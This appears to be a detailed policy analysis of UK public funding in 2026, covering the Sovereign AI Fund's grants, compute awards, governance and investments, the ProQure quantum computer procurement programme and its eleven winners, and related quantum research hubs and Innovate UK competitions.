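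The £282 million seems to cover grants and a scheme for buying products from start-ups. The grants pay for datasets and automated laboratories that several companies can use. A market note for American exporters, the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), put the first grants at $1.3 million to $12 million each (about £1 million to £9 million) and mentioned a larger programme of up to $215 million (about £160 million), still subject to approval. The buying scheme is worth up to £100 million. The larger programme and the buying scheme add up to about £260 million, and the first grants could easily account for the other £22 million.

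Computing time is the other main kind of support. A start-up can get up to 1 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, a national network of supercomputers. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most AI models run on, and a million GPU hours is enough to run 1,000 of them for about six weeks. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) values the unit's first 3 million hours at about £14 million, so a full allocation is worth a little under £5 million.

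This computing time probably does not come out of the £500 million. In a December letter to the Commons science committee, Kendall (2025) listed the fund separately from £250 million for expanding public computing, which researchers and start-ups would use free of charge. Some recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal in return, meaning a chance to invest before the company turns to others. The public can share in a company's success only if the fund finds more money to buy the shares.

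By June the unit had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours of computing time, more than 20 times the 3 million hours it had awarded, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The unit promised to double the time available to start-ups, but 6 million hours would still meet only about a tenth of the demand.

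Companies that the fund invests in also get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for research staff.

### Who decides

The government changed how it would invest the money before the fund opened. Narayan told Parliament in September 2025 that the unit would invest through the British Business Bank (*Sovereign AI Unit*, 2025). By May 2026, the government had given that role to British Technology Investments Ltd, a company that DSIT already owned. The bank now invests its own money in some of the same start-ups.

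According to Narayan's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but an investment committee makes nearly all decisions about individual companies. The committee can approve deals up to a set limit, and the board of British Technology Investments may decide exceptional cases. The committee reports monthly to that board and to a strategy board that oversees the whole programme.

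Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, chairs the committee. She was previously a venture capitalist and is Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. In reply to a parliamentary question about possible conflicts of interest, Narayan said that Ashman had won a five-stage civil service competition with more than 60 candidates and that ministers had no part in it. Ashman must stay out of any decision where she has a real or perceived conflict, under terms agreed with DSIT's most senior official.

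The role of James Wise, the unit's chair, is less clear. Wise was still a partner at Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm, when the fund opened. Asked in another parliamentary question what part the chair would play in approving investments, Narayan did not mention the chair. Neither answer covered what happens if Balderton has a stake in a company that applies. A recusal rule for the managing partner is a reasonable safeguard, but the same risk applies to anyone who influences the choice of investments and also invests privately.

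Wise stressed the fund's speed at the launch, where he described meeting a company's founders on a Monday, checking the business on Tuesday and deciding on Wednesday (Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026)). Popular start-ups can fill a funding round in days, so a slow public investor would miss many of them. But one day is still a very short time for checks when public money is involved, even if private investors in the same round have done their own.

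The fund usually invests early in a company's life, on market terms and alongside private investors. It typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. The news site 150sec reported that the maximum on the fund's website was £20 million when the fund opened, but by May the unit had set it at £10 million. Awards and contracts now have the same limit, according to the Sovereign AI website.

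To qualify for computing time, a company must do substantial AI research and development in the UK. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: strategic relevance to the country, technical quality, a route to growth, and a real need for large amounts of computing. The unit has now closed the round for computing time.

### Investments and awards since April 2026

By 6 December 2026 the fund had announced share purchases in at least seven companies and computing time for six others. It announced the Callosum investment and all six computing awards at its launch. Ineffable Intelligence followed on 27 April, and by 20 May the fund had added Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). In *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, the government counted OLIX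 as the fifth company but did not name the fourth. The two most recent investments are in Fractile, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), and Agon, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Company | Support | Amount from the fund | Whole funding round, if known |
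|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum (software that makes different AI chips work together) | Shares | Not published | – |
| 16 April | Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey | Computing time | Over 3 million GPU hours between them, worth about £14 million | – |
| 27 April | Ineffable Intelligence (AI that learns from its own experience) | Shares; British Business Bank also invested | Not published | – |
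| By 20 May | Isomorphic Labs (drug design) | Shares | Not published | – |
| June or July | Fourth company, unnamed in the OLIX release | Shares | Not published | – |
| 30 July | OLIX (AI chips) | Shares | Not published | "Nine-figure" |
| 11 November | Fractile (AI chips) | Shares; British Business Bank also invested | Not published | Over £500 million |
| 23 November | Agon (simulations for training and testing military AI) | Shares; National Security Strategic Investment Fund also invested | Not published | $70 million |

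At the end of July the government said 11 companies had received support of any kind. Five had sold shares to the fund and six had received computing time at the launch, so the fund does not seem to have given computing time to any more companies by then, despite its promise in June.

The amount the fund has contracted to invest is not public. In *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the government said it does not comment on individual investments because the figures are commercially sensitive. At the typical £1 million to £10 million each, the fund's seven stakes would cost between £7 million and £70 million. A total near £70 million is unlikely, since the fund had only £49.8 million for such deals in 2026-27 before the October Budget, or about £7 million per stake.

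Even £70 million would be 14 per cent of the original £500 million. The £14 million is the estimated value of computing time, which companies do not receive as cash. The government announced £282 million for research and development but does not appear to have published any winners of the grants or the buying scheme by early December.

The unit also spent money before the fund opened. In her December letter, Kendall mentioned £8 million for OpenBind, a drug-discovery consortium, and support for a £5 million fellowship scheme for AI in science. The fund's budget began in April 2026, so these sums probably do not count towards the £500 million.

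### The £100 million competition

On 31 August 2026 John Healey, who had succeeded Reeves as Chancellor, opened the buying scheme at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The government called it a *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. In fact £100 million is the most that the scheme can spend over its whole life, and Healey opened only the first four competitions:

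- The Department of Health and Social Care wants AI that automates work and coordinates care in the NHS.
- BIST and the Scaling Inference Lab, part of the research agency ARIA, want more efficient AI computing.
- The Ministry of Defence wants to connect its data and AI systems securely.
- The National Cyber Security Centre wants ways to test and manage the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

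Start-ups and small and medium-sized firms can apply if they are registered in the UK and are developing their AI there. Their technology must be past early research but not yet ready for wide use. The Sovereign AI team, the departments involved and independent experts assess the applications. Winners build a demonstration system with a department, keep the intellectual property and may receive some of the money upfront. The unit held a briefing for suppliers on 7 September. It plans to hold more competitions after testing the scheme with the first four.

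A contract of this kind may help a small company more than an investment of the same size. The founders give up no shares, and they gain a government customer they can mention to other buyers. But the benefit depends on what happens after the demonstration, because the scheme does not commit a department to buying the finished product.

The £100 million very probably comes out of the £500 million. The government described it as the latest part of Sovereign AI's support, without calling it extra money, and it fits within the £282 million research offer from April. Kendall's letter includes a separate £100 million for buying British AI chips once they reach a set level of performance.

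### The October 2026 top-up

Four days before his Budget of 28 October, Healey promised the fund an additional £60 million to invest directly in companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The fund probably has £218 million available for shares, so this would be an increase of more than a quarter. The £60 million may not be additional to the science budget, however.

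The size of the increase is uncertain. On Budget day, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also reported £60 million, but on 23 November the Cabinet Office said the Chancellor had added £140 million. By early December the Sovereign AI website gave the fund's size as "£600M+", which fits a total of £640 million but not £560 million. The Treasury's £60 million was specifically for direct investment, so the other £80 million may be for grants or contracts, though this is a guess. The government does not seem to have explained the difference.

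Healey also added physical and industrial AI to the areas the fund invests in. This covers robots, autonomous systems, and AI in manufacturing, energy and logistics. The fund already had five priorities: computing, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety.

### What "sovereign" means

The Commons committee had asked Kendall to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it Britain had, and explain how to measure it. Kendall defined it as "ensuring the UK has what it needs to become a global leader in AI", which included domestic computing infrastructure and British companies able to compete with established ones. She then listed funding programmes, but did not assess Britain's current capability or explain how to measure it.

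This is a goal for an industry more than a test of independence. A stricter definition might require that British hospitals or the armed forces be able to keep using AI if a foreign supplier cut them off. Leong (2025), a government whip in the House of Lords, came closer to that when he described the unit's mission, in a letter to another peer, partly in terms of Britain's ability to gain access and influence.

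Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argues for a "sovereign edge" rather than self-sufficiency, in which Britain concentrates on a few areas where its companies could become indispensable to the rest of the world. If other countries need British chips or software, they have a reason to keep selling Britain what it lacks. This is more realistic for a £500 million fund than trying to replace every foreign supplier, but it works only if the companies stay under British influence once they succeed.

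The fund's stated criteria do not include British ownership. In the OLIX release, the UK government said that the start-ups it supports have their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of their staff in Britain. A company needs to meet only one of these criteria. Odyssey, which received computing time, also has operations in California. Alphabet, Google's American parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs.

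### Can £500 million keep companies in Britain?

British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to DSIT figures reported by Computer Weekly (2026). If the fund's money were spread evenly at £125 million a year, it would equal about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. The £49.8 million the fund has for investments in 2026-27 is less than 1 per cent of that total.

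The Fractile deal shows how small the fund is compared with the largest companies. Fractile raised more in one round than the fund's original budget, and the round valued the company at over £5 billion. If the fund put in £10 million, it provided at most 2 per cent of the round and owns at most 0.2 per cent of the company. A shareholder that small cannot stop a sale or a move abroad unless it has negotiated special rights, and the fund says it invests on market terms. The same £10 million would have bought about 3 per cent of Agon, which investors valued at $450 million.

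Money may not be the main problem. The European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* (2026) noted that OpenAI had paused a British data centre project days before the launch, and took this as a sign that energy costs and regulation were holding back investment. The think tank Policy Connect's *The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Unit* asked whether Britain's infrastructure would keep pace with other countries'. In the Lords on 1 June, a peer asked what would keep companies in Britain once they were ready to grow. The minister replied that this would take more than the fund, and pointed to public computing, government purchasing and special zones for data centres (Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*).

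The fund is also only one source of public investment. In June, Reeves announced in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the British Business Bank would put £150 million into a single private fund for companies such as AI hardware makers. That is about three times what the Sovereign AI Fund had to invest in the whole year.

The unit responds to the objection about size by saying that it does not need to outspend anyone, because its money will draw in private money. An early investment can pay for the work that persuades larger investors to join, and a government contract can give them evidence of demand. Free computing time can cut one of a young AI company's biggest costs, so the private money it raises lasts longer. All three effects should be strongest in small companies that few investors have noticed.

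The evidence of the fund's effect is weak so far, because it has mostly invested in companies that could already attract money. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in 2026, before the fund invested. Agon had raised about $30 million before its November round, in which several private firms also took part. British start-ups raised more than £3 billion in the three months before the fund opened. Large private rounds alongside the fund would therefore be likely even if it made no difference.

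Narayan has said that the government will judge the fund partly on private capital raised and on keeping important companies in the UK, but gave no target for either. A fair test would compare companies the fund backed with similar ones it turned down, to see which later raised more private money and which stayed in Britain. The 200 or more applications for computing time could make this comparison possible in a few years.

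The evidence for grants is better. Research cited in Kendall's letter found that, six years after receiving their first public research grant, businesses employed 21 per cent more people and had 23 per cent higher turnover than similar firms without one. This supports the fund's research offer more than its share purchases, and it does not show whether the firms stayed British-owned.

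## The promise to buy up to £1 billion of quantum computers

The newly announced part of the package is the government's promise to buy large quantum computers, of a kind that no company can yet supply. It intends to spend up to £1 billion on them after 2030. Until then, the ProQure programme pays companies to build prototypes. The government announced the first awards, totalling more than £140 million for eleven companies, on 5 December 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation*, 2026).

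### How a promise to buy can pay for development

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet if it meets certain conditions. Investors hesitate to fund a product that may have no customers, and the promise gives them a reason to pay for its development. The government pays only if the product works, whereas it would pay a research grant even if the attempt failed. Donor governments, including Britain's, have used an advance market commitment to get pneumococcal vaccines to poorer countries.

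The value of the promise to an investor depends on its conditions and on how likely the government is to keep it. Suppose a company needs £40 million to develop a quantum computer, has a 60 per cent chance of getting it to work, and has no potential customers other than the government. If the government buys the machine, the company makes £100 million after the cost of building it.

| What the government has promised | Calculation | Expected return |
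|---|---|---|
| A binding contract to buy any machine that meets a published standard | 60% × £100m | £60m |
| The same, but investors see only a 60% chance that a later government will pay | 60% × 60% × £100m | £36m |
| A binding promise to buy, but the company has only an even chance of beating a rival | 60% × 50% × £100m | £30m |
| A 60% chance that a later government will pay, and an even chance of beating a rival | 60% × 60% × 50% × £100m | £18m |

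Every row has the same machine and price, but only the first promise is worth more than the £40 million the company needs.

Waiting for payment reduces its value further. To an investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year, £60 million in five years' time is worth about £30 million today, so even the binding contract would no longer justify the investment. If the government also paid £14 million of the development cost, the investor would need to put in only £26 million and could go ahead. This is the argument for paying companies during development as well as promising to buy from them, and ProQure does both.

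### Two development phases and a separate purchase

The competition for the first contracts opened on 27 March 2026, ten days after the announcement, and closed on 29 May. The rules are in Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation*, which sets out two development phases and a later purchase.

| Stage | Timing | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | October 2026 to September 2028, as planned | Up to £14 million per company | Improve the technology and open a testbed to outside users |
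| Phase 2 | After phase 1; no dates in the rules | Up to £75 million per company | Build a complete quantum computer that can solve practical problems |
| Purchase | After 2030 | Up to £1 billion in total | Buy large quantum computers |

Phase 1 projects last 18 to 24 months. Before July 2028, three months before the phase ends, each company must have a working testbed that experienced outside users can program. It must also provide training material and a live display of the machine's performance. Projects that cannot deliver this are ineligible, which rules out companies that have only a design.

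Companies that pass the phase 1 assessments can apply for phase 2 if invited. They would have to show that they are ready to manufacture their machines and that people will use them.

In Phase 1, Innovate UK pays all of a project's eligible costs but allows no profit margin. It pays quarterly for completed milestones, so a company receiving £12.7 million over two years would have to finance about £1.6 million of work each quarter before being paid. The £14 million limit includes VAT, so a VAT-registered company can do at most about £11.7 million of work. Companies keep the intellectual property they create but must give the funder some rights to use it free of charge.

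### How Innovate UK judges the companies

Five independent assessors review each written application. They score it on:

- how well it fits the competition and the government's quantum computing mission
- whether the technology is sound and feasible
- how new it is, and whether the company is free to use the necessary intellectual property in the UK
- the project plan and the handling of risks
- the skills and experience of the team
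- whether the costs are realistic and justified
- the commercial potential and the advantage over rival products.

The best applicants then present to a panel for up to 40 minutes and answer questions for up to 70. The interview score normally replaces the written one. A high score does not guarantee a contract, because Innovate UK wants a mix of technologies, locations and stages of development.

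Once the work is under way, Innovate UK applies a second set of criteria. It assesses how well the project still fits the programme's aims, how well the company is delivering the contract, and its scientific, technical, industrial and commercial performance at each milestone. These criteria matter more in the long run because they determine who can apply for up to £75 million.

Under the rules, companies propose their own measurable targets instead of having to reach a common number of qubits or calculations. This is reasonable when the technologies differ so much, but it will make the companies harder to compare in 2028 and leave a lot to the assessors' judgement. Independent testing should help. The NQCC has developed its own benchmarks and expects to provide technical evidence as officials narrow down the technologies and suppliers.

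### How firm the promise is

The government does not buy a computer in either of the first two phases. Innovate UK says these phases will "help inform" a later purchase. Taking part in phase 1 gives a company no automatic right to compete for that purchase. The rules also do not reserve it for participants, so other companies might be able to bid.

The government sounded more encouraging in March, when it said it would invite the most promising companies to deliver larger machines for scientists, businesses and the public sector. A company that read only that passage, which the NQCC quoted, could easily conclude that success in the early phases leads to a sale.

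The NQCC calls the £1 billion an "advanced market commitment", but the government does not appear to have published a price, a number of machines or a performance standard. An NQCC article comes closest to a standard, describing machines that can carry out a billion quantum operations by 2031, which means completing roughly a billion steps before errors spoil the result. But a footnote to the article gives the target date for a billion operations as 2033, after a million in 2030. Reaching a billion by 2031 instead would require a thousandfold improvement in about a year. A company needs to know which date applies to work out how much money to raise.

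ProQure is closest to the last row of the example above. The purchase has no settled budget, so a later government has to find the money. A company may also have to beat rivals from outside the programme. Even in phase 1, Innovate UK can withdraw funding without notice if the government drops its commitment. The promise is better described as a statement of intent than as a strict advance market commitment.

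The government has gone further with its plan to buy British AI chips than with its quantum promise. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (8 December 2026) reported that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai would supply equipment for national research computing, apparently under the chip plan. Fractile and OLIX also have investment from the Sovereign AI Fund. The contracts show that the government can turn a promise to buy technology into orders, although AI chips are much closer to being finished products than large quantum computers are.

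The government has good reasons not to fix the terms of its quantum promise yet. Nobody knows which technology will work best at a large scale, or what a useful machine will cost in the 2030s. A standard set in 2026 might favour the wrong design, and a price set now could turn out far too high. The government could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a standard once it has seen the testbeds and a budget after the next Spending Review.

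Even a doubtful promise may influence investors if the sum is large enough. British quantum start-ups have raised just over £1 billion of private capital in total, according to the NQCC, so the purchase could roughly match that. Chris Ballance, the president of quantum computing at IonQ, one of the eleven winners, said that ProQure "sends a clear demand signal to the market" (Indaco (2026), in *Oxford-affiliated companies selected to help build UK’s first fault-tolerant quantum computer*). But his company benefits from the programme, so an investor who put in more money because of the purchase would be better evidence.

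### Which budget pays for the first two phases

The £1 billion is only for the later purchase. *Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Charlotte Deane, the senior official responsible for this work at UKRI, calling ProQure "part of UKRI's Quantum Technologies Priority Programme". The money for Phase 1 therefore almost certainly comes from the "over £500 million" for quantum computing within the four-year pot.

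The December announcement called the £140 million "new funding". The award is new, but the money comes from a budget that was already public, so adding it to the £2.5 billion package would count it twice.

It is less certain which budget will pay for phase 2. Innovate UK has kept the right to move money between the phases, which suggests that the two share a budget. But if phase 2 takes more than 18 months, some of the cost will fall after March 2030, when the settled budgets end.

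### The eleven winners

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, described the awards as the first in a series of announcements on rebuilding British industry. The awards average about £12.7 million. The table lists eight of the eleven companies.

| Company | Type of quantum computer | Phase 1 project | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegiq | Photonic | A prototype made of modular chips that are suitable for mass production | – |
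| Diraq | Silicon spin | An open-access testbed for research on error correction | – |
| Infleqtion | Neutral atom | A machine with 1,000 physical qubits | £14 million |
| IonQ (formerly Oxford Ionics) | Trapped ion | A 256-qubit machine, built in Oxford and then run at the NQCC | £12.9 million |
| OQC | Superconducting | A testbed at the NQCC to demonstrate error correction | – |
| ORCA Computing | Photonic | A testbed connected to the national supercomputer network | – |
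| Quantinuum | Trapped ion | A testbed that combines trapped ions with networking and error correction | – |
| Quantum Motion | Silicon spin | A machine made with standard chip manufacturing methods, for work on materials, batteries and chemistry | – |

The two published amounts come from the companies themselves, IonQ (2026) and Infleqtion (2026). Infleqtion's amount is the maximum. If the total is £140 million, the other nine companies share about £113 million, an average of £12.6 million each.

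The eight companies use five kinds of qubit. Trapped-ion machines hold electrically charged atoms with electric fields, while neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms with lasers. Photonic machines use particles of light. Silicon spin qubits are single electrons in a chip, and superconducting qubits are tiny circuits that work only near absolute zero. Innovate UK said it wanted this variety, which reduces the risk of relying on a technology that later fails. But it also means some of the money will very probably go to technologies the government never buys.

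The qubit counts in the table are a poor guide to which machine is better. To correct errors, a computer combines many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Infleqtion says this takes from ten to more than 1,000 physical qubits, so its planned machine could have at most about 100 logical qubits, and possibly none. A smaller machine with fewer errors might run longer calculations than a larger one with more errors.

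None of these projects is due to produce the kind of computer the government hopes to buy. EconoTimes' *Britain Chooses Quantinuum for Experimental Trapped-Ion Quantum Platform* (2026) noted that Quantinuum's award is for an experimental platform, not a finished fault-tolerant machine, which can keep errors under control throughout a long calculation.

Five of the eight also won contracts in an earlier, smaller competition: Aegiq, ORCA, Quantum Motion, Oxford Ionics and Infleqtion (then called ColdQuanta). NQCC's *Science Minister Andrew Griffith announces the results of the £30m quantum computing* lists the seven winners, which were to build testbeds in Oxfordshire by March 2025. The average award was about £4.3 million, a third of the ProQure average. Through the earlier contracts, officials gained some experience of how these companies deliver before committing larger sums.

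#### More companies and a later announcement than planned

Innovate UK planned to award at most ten contracts of up to £14 million each. Ten contracts at the maximum would have cost £140 million, and eleven would have cost £154 million. The government seems to have paid for an eleventh company by giving most of them less than the maximum, with little or no increase in the total.

The timetable appears to have slipped. Innovate UK planned to tell applicants the result on 11 August, award the contracts on 17 September and start the projects on 1 October, but the public announcement came 11 weeks after the planned contract date. Even then, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote that the firms "will be contracted", and EconoTimes reported that the awards were still subject to final contracts. Yet Infleqtion said that Innovate UK had awarded it a contract, and so did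 Quantinuum (2026). Some companies may have signed before others, or Infleqtion and Quantinuum may have used "contract" loosely.

In early December, the £140 million had therefore been announced but not fully contracted. Probably none of it had been spent, because under the rules even a project that started on time in October could not claim its first quarterly payment until the end of December.

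A late start need not delay the end of phase 1. A project that begins on 1 January 2027 can still run for 21 months before the deadline of 30 September 2028. But if the testbed deadline does not change, the company would have 18 months to get its machine working instead of 21. An 18-month project could start as late as 1 April 2027, but that would leave only 15 months for the testbed.

### From eleven companies to a few

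If all eleven companies went on to phase 2 and received the maximum, the cost would be:

11 × £75 million = £825 million

UKRI plans to spend £595 million on all quantum technologies in 2028-29 and 2029-30 combined, so it could not afford this within its current budget. About £360 million of the "over £500 million" for computing is left after phase 1. That would pay for four contracts of £75 million, leaving £60 million for all other work on quantum computing over the four years. Two or three full-size contracts look more realistic, unless the government offers smaller ones or spreads the payments beyond March 2030.

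A company that won the maximum in both phases would have received £89 million of public money before selling the government any machines. A company that dropped out in 2028 could find it harder to raise private money, because investors would know the government's assessors had examined its technology and preferred others. The selection for phase 2 may therefore affect the industry more than the first awards did.

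Narrowing the field could also raise the price for the government, because if only two or three companies can build a suitable machine by 2030, they will be in a strong position to negotiate. This may be why Innovate UK has avoided promising the purchase to companies in the programme. Keeping the purchase open to others would protect the taxpayer, but it makes the promise worth less to the companies the government is trying to help.

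The United States is also running a staged contest, in which DARPA, its defence research agency, is testing whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In October DARPA moved Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq into the final stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Atom Computing said this stage brings up to $300 million (about £225 million), three times the limit for a phase 2 contract.

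Two of these companies, IonQ and Diraq, are also ProQure winners. Innovate UK does not fund work that directly duplicates what another British or international programme already funds, so the two companies have to keep the projects separate. Innovate UK's officials will need to check this carefully, because both programmes fund progress towards the same kind of machine.

### Are the winners British?

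The competition was open to companies of any size from any country, subject to sanctions, although Reeves spoke in March of the "first UK companies" and the December press release had "Britain's quantum pioneers" in its title. The winning company must do most of the work itself and in the UK. It must also intend to exploit the results in or from the UK, and show that it can operate and maintain a complete quantum computer there.

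At least three of the eleven winners are foreign companies or belong to one. IonQ and Infleqtion are American, and Diraq is Australian. Quantinuum is harder to classify. It was formed by merging a Cambridge company with the quantum business of the American manufacturer Honeywell, and it is listed on Nasdaq in New York. It employs more than 200 people in London, Cambridge and Oxford, according to EconoTimes. The other four in the table, Aegiq, OQC, ORCA and Quantum Motion, started in Britain. "UK-based", which the government also used in December, describes the group more accurately than "British".

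IonQ's British business shows how difficult a nationality test would be. Physicists from the University of Oxford founded it as Oxford Ionics, which announced in June 2025 that IonQ had agreed to buy it. Under a rule requiring British ownership, the sale would have made the business ineligible, even though it kept much the same team in the same city.

The main argument for admitting foreign companies is that Britain gets better machines and a wider choice. Infleqtion had already delivered a 100-qubit computer to the NQCC. Foreign companies also bring investment. IonQ is paying for a research centre, with its own 256-qubit machine, at the University of Cambridge. Cambridge Enterprise calls this the university's largest corporate research partnership. British suppliers can benefit too. Quantinuum is working with two Cambridge companies, Nu Quantum and Riverlane. Riverlane, which specialises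 in error correction, is also a partner in OQC's project, so it could gain whichever type of computer succeeds.

Supporters of a British-only rule could reply that where the work is done matters less than who controls the company afterwards. Under the current rules, a foreign parent keeps the intellectual property. It must intend to use the results in or from Britain, but that intention is hard to enforce once the project ends, and the parent could then move the research abroad. A listed company such as IonQ can also raise money on the stock market, so £12.9 million probably makes less difference to it than to a small start-up. The NQCC reported that Vallance's top priority was to keep British quantum start-ups in the country as they grow, and paying their larger foreign rivals could work against that.

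For phase 1, the open rule is more convincing because the sums are fairly small, companies cannot charge a profit, and officials need to find out which technology works before they spend more. The case for it is weaker for the purchase, because a foreign supplier could make a large profit and the country might depend on it for repairs and software for years. The government could deal with some of this in the contract, for example by requiring British-based maintenance staff, a stock of spare parts and the right to keep running the machine if the supplier is sold. It does not appear to have said whether the purchase will be open to foreign companies on the same terms.

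## The money for quantum researchers, hubs and companies

In the March package, the UK government gave an extra £13.8 million to five university-led research hubs. It also said that researchers in healthcare, clean energy and national security would be "among the first to get access" to the technology, but the package contains no separate fund for those fields.

An equal split would give each hub £2.76 million, about a fifth of the average ProQure award to a single company.

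### The five research hubs

The hubs' existing grants are much larger. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds physics and engineering research, invited bids of £15 million to £19.5 million each (EPSRC's *Quantum Technology Research Hubs*, 2023). The five hubs received a total of £106 million, and their partners promised cash and other help worth more than £54 million (UKRI's *Five hubs launched to ensure the UK benefits from quantum future*). The £106 million is more than the £97.5 million that five maximum grants would have totalled, probably because medical and biological research funders also backed the biomedical hub.

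The £13.8 million therefore adds about 13 per cent to the hubs' public funding. Neither DSIT nor UKRI appears to have published each hub's share or how long the money will last. If it is spread over four years, like the budget it comes from, each hub will get an average of £690,000 a year, enough to pay for a small research team but not a new laboratory.

The hub directors' comments in March suggest that the money is mainly for bringing existing research closer to use. Dominic O'Brien, who runs the Oxford hub, expected to support more research collaborations and possibly start-ups. David Cumming in Glasgow mentioned industry partnerships and British supply chains.

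| Hub | Led by | Example of its work | Which of the three fields it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-BIOMED (biomedical sensing) | University College London and Cambridge | Wearable brain scanners for people with epilepsy | Healthcare |
| QuSIT (sensing, imaging and timing) | Birmingham | Cameras that locate greenhouse gas leaks | Clean energy, healthcare |
| IQN (networks) | Heriot-Watt | Communications secured by quantum methods | National security |
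| QCi3 (computing) | Oxford | Hardware and software for large quantum computers | None directly, but possibly all three later |
| QEPNT (navigation and timing) | Glasgow | Clocks that keep accurate time without satellites | National security, and the electricity grid |

Clean energy has the weakest claim of the three, because no hub specialises in it. The Glasgow clocks are useful there because electricity grids rely on satellite time signals that an attacker can jam or fake. The Heriot-Watt hub also overlaps with computing, as it aims to link quantum computers across the country, according to Intelligent CIO's *Over £100 million boost to UK quantum hubs*.

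DSIT did not say which technology researchers would get early access to. UKRI promised them "the world's most advanced quantum computers", so DSIT probably meant those. But people developing sensors, such as brain scanners or gas cameras, may never need a quantum computer. The government does not appear to have published a priority list for the three fields. The closest thing to a rule is in an £11.4 million research competition, where EPSRC said the NQCC might give winning projects time on its testbeds and other quantum hardware.

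### Who awards the larger sums

Innovate UK awards most of the money for companies, and EPSRC awards most of the money for universities. Innovate UK's contracts, like ProQure's, cover the whole cost of a project, and foreign organisations can usually bid for them. Its grants cover up to 70 per cent of a small company's project costs, 60 per cent of a medium-sized company's and 50 per cent of a large one's, and the company has to find the rest itself.

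Grant recipients must also be registered in the UK, do their project work there and intend to exploit the results there. These conditions matter to British firms that compete with larger foreign ones. In November Sebastian Weidt of Universal Quantum, a quantum computing company in Sussex, complained that too much British contract money for quantum computing was going abroad (Ingham, 2026, *Universal Quantum launches chip and calls for more UK quantum funding*). His company would gain from a change in the rules. The grant conditions address only part of his complaint, because a foreign company's British subsidiary can still apply.

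The table shows the main competitions and awards outside ProQure, as of 6 December 2026.

| Line in the March package | Who awards it | Competitions and awards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, over £500 million | Innovate UK and EPSRC | £33 million for hardware; £11.4 million for research; a further call to link quantum computers with supercomputers | No published winners found |
| Sensing and navigation, £205 million | Innovate UK | £32.8 million for supply chains; £14.3 million for adoption; £50 million for product development | Six businesses share the £50 million |
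| Networking, £125 million | Innovate UK | £20 million for components | No published winners found |
| Infrastructure, £90 million | Not stated | None identified | – |
| Skills centre, £12 million | EPSRC | Up to £11.3 million for one centre | Probably the UK Quantum SuperConnector |
| Testing, £20 million | UKRI | No open competition identified | NQCC and Quantum Software Lab, named in March |
| Research hubs, £13.8 million | UKRI | No open competition identified | The five existing hubs |

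These sums come to about £207 million, or a fifth of the four-year budget. ProQure's first contracts bring the total to about a third. That is not slow for the first nine months, because UKRI planned to spend only £169 million on quantum technology in 2026-27 and most of these projects will run for two years or more.

### How one competition worked

Innovate UK's competition for quantum sensor and navigation contracts predates the March package, but it shows how the agency turns a budget into awards. Innovate UK opened it on 19 May 2025 with up to £14 million including VAT, closed it on 2 July and told applicants the result on 4 August. It expected to fund 10 to 15 projects, each costing between £500,000 and £1.5 million and lasting up to seven months.

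Innovate UK considered both the assessors' scores and the mix of projects, as it later did for ProQure. Each winner had to produce a plan for developing its product and a report with evidence, such as test results, that the product could do what its customers needed. At this stage Innovate UK was paying to find out which ideas were close to becoming products, and did not promise to buy any of them.

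It awarded £14.8 million to 14 projects, an average of about £1.06 million each, based on figures in UKRI's *Winners of Contracts for Innovation quantum funding announced*. The total was £800,000 more than it had advertised, which the rules allowed.

| Purpose | Winners |
|---|---|
| Accurate timing without satellites | Aquark, Nascent Semiconductor, Quantum Fabrix, Xairos UK |
| Healthcare | Cerca Magnetics (brain scanner for epilepsy), NPL Management (analysis of molecules in blood), Siloton (eye scanner on a chip) |
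| Detecting radio signals | BT, ColdQuanta UK |
| Detecting single particles of light | Fraunhofer UK Research (laser imaging through fog and smoke), Toshiba Europe (faster detectors) |
| Train navigation | MoniRail |
| Finding tunnels and voids underground | Delta.g |
| Fusion energy | Curtiss-Wright Wimborne (measuring tritium, a reactor fuel) |

Healthcare companies won three of these contracts, together worth up to £4.5 million. Each contract had a named product and a deadline, a much firmer commitment than the hubs' promise of early access. The hubs can benefit from such contracts too. Delta.g, for example, planned to work on its gravity sensor with the Birmingham hub.

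Several winners had received public money before. MoniRail was building on an earlier Innovate UK project. Aquark had trialled its clock with the Royal Navy and the National Physical Laboratory, and already had Innovate UK contracts, according to Startups Magazine. Innovate UK can use a company's record to judge whether it will deliver, but this makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

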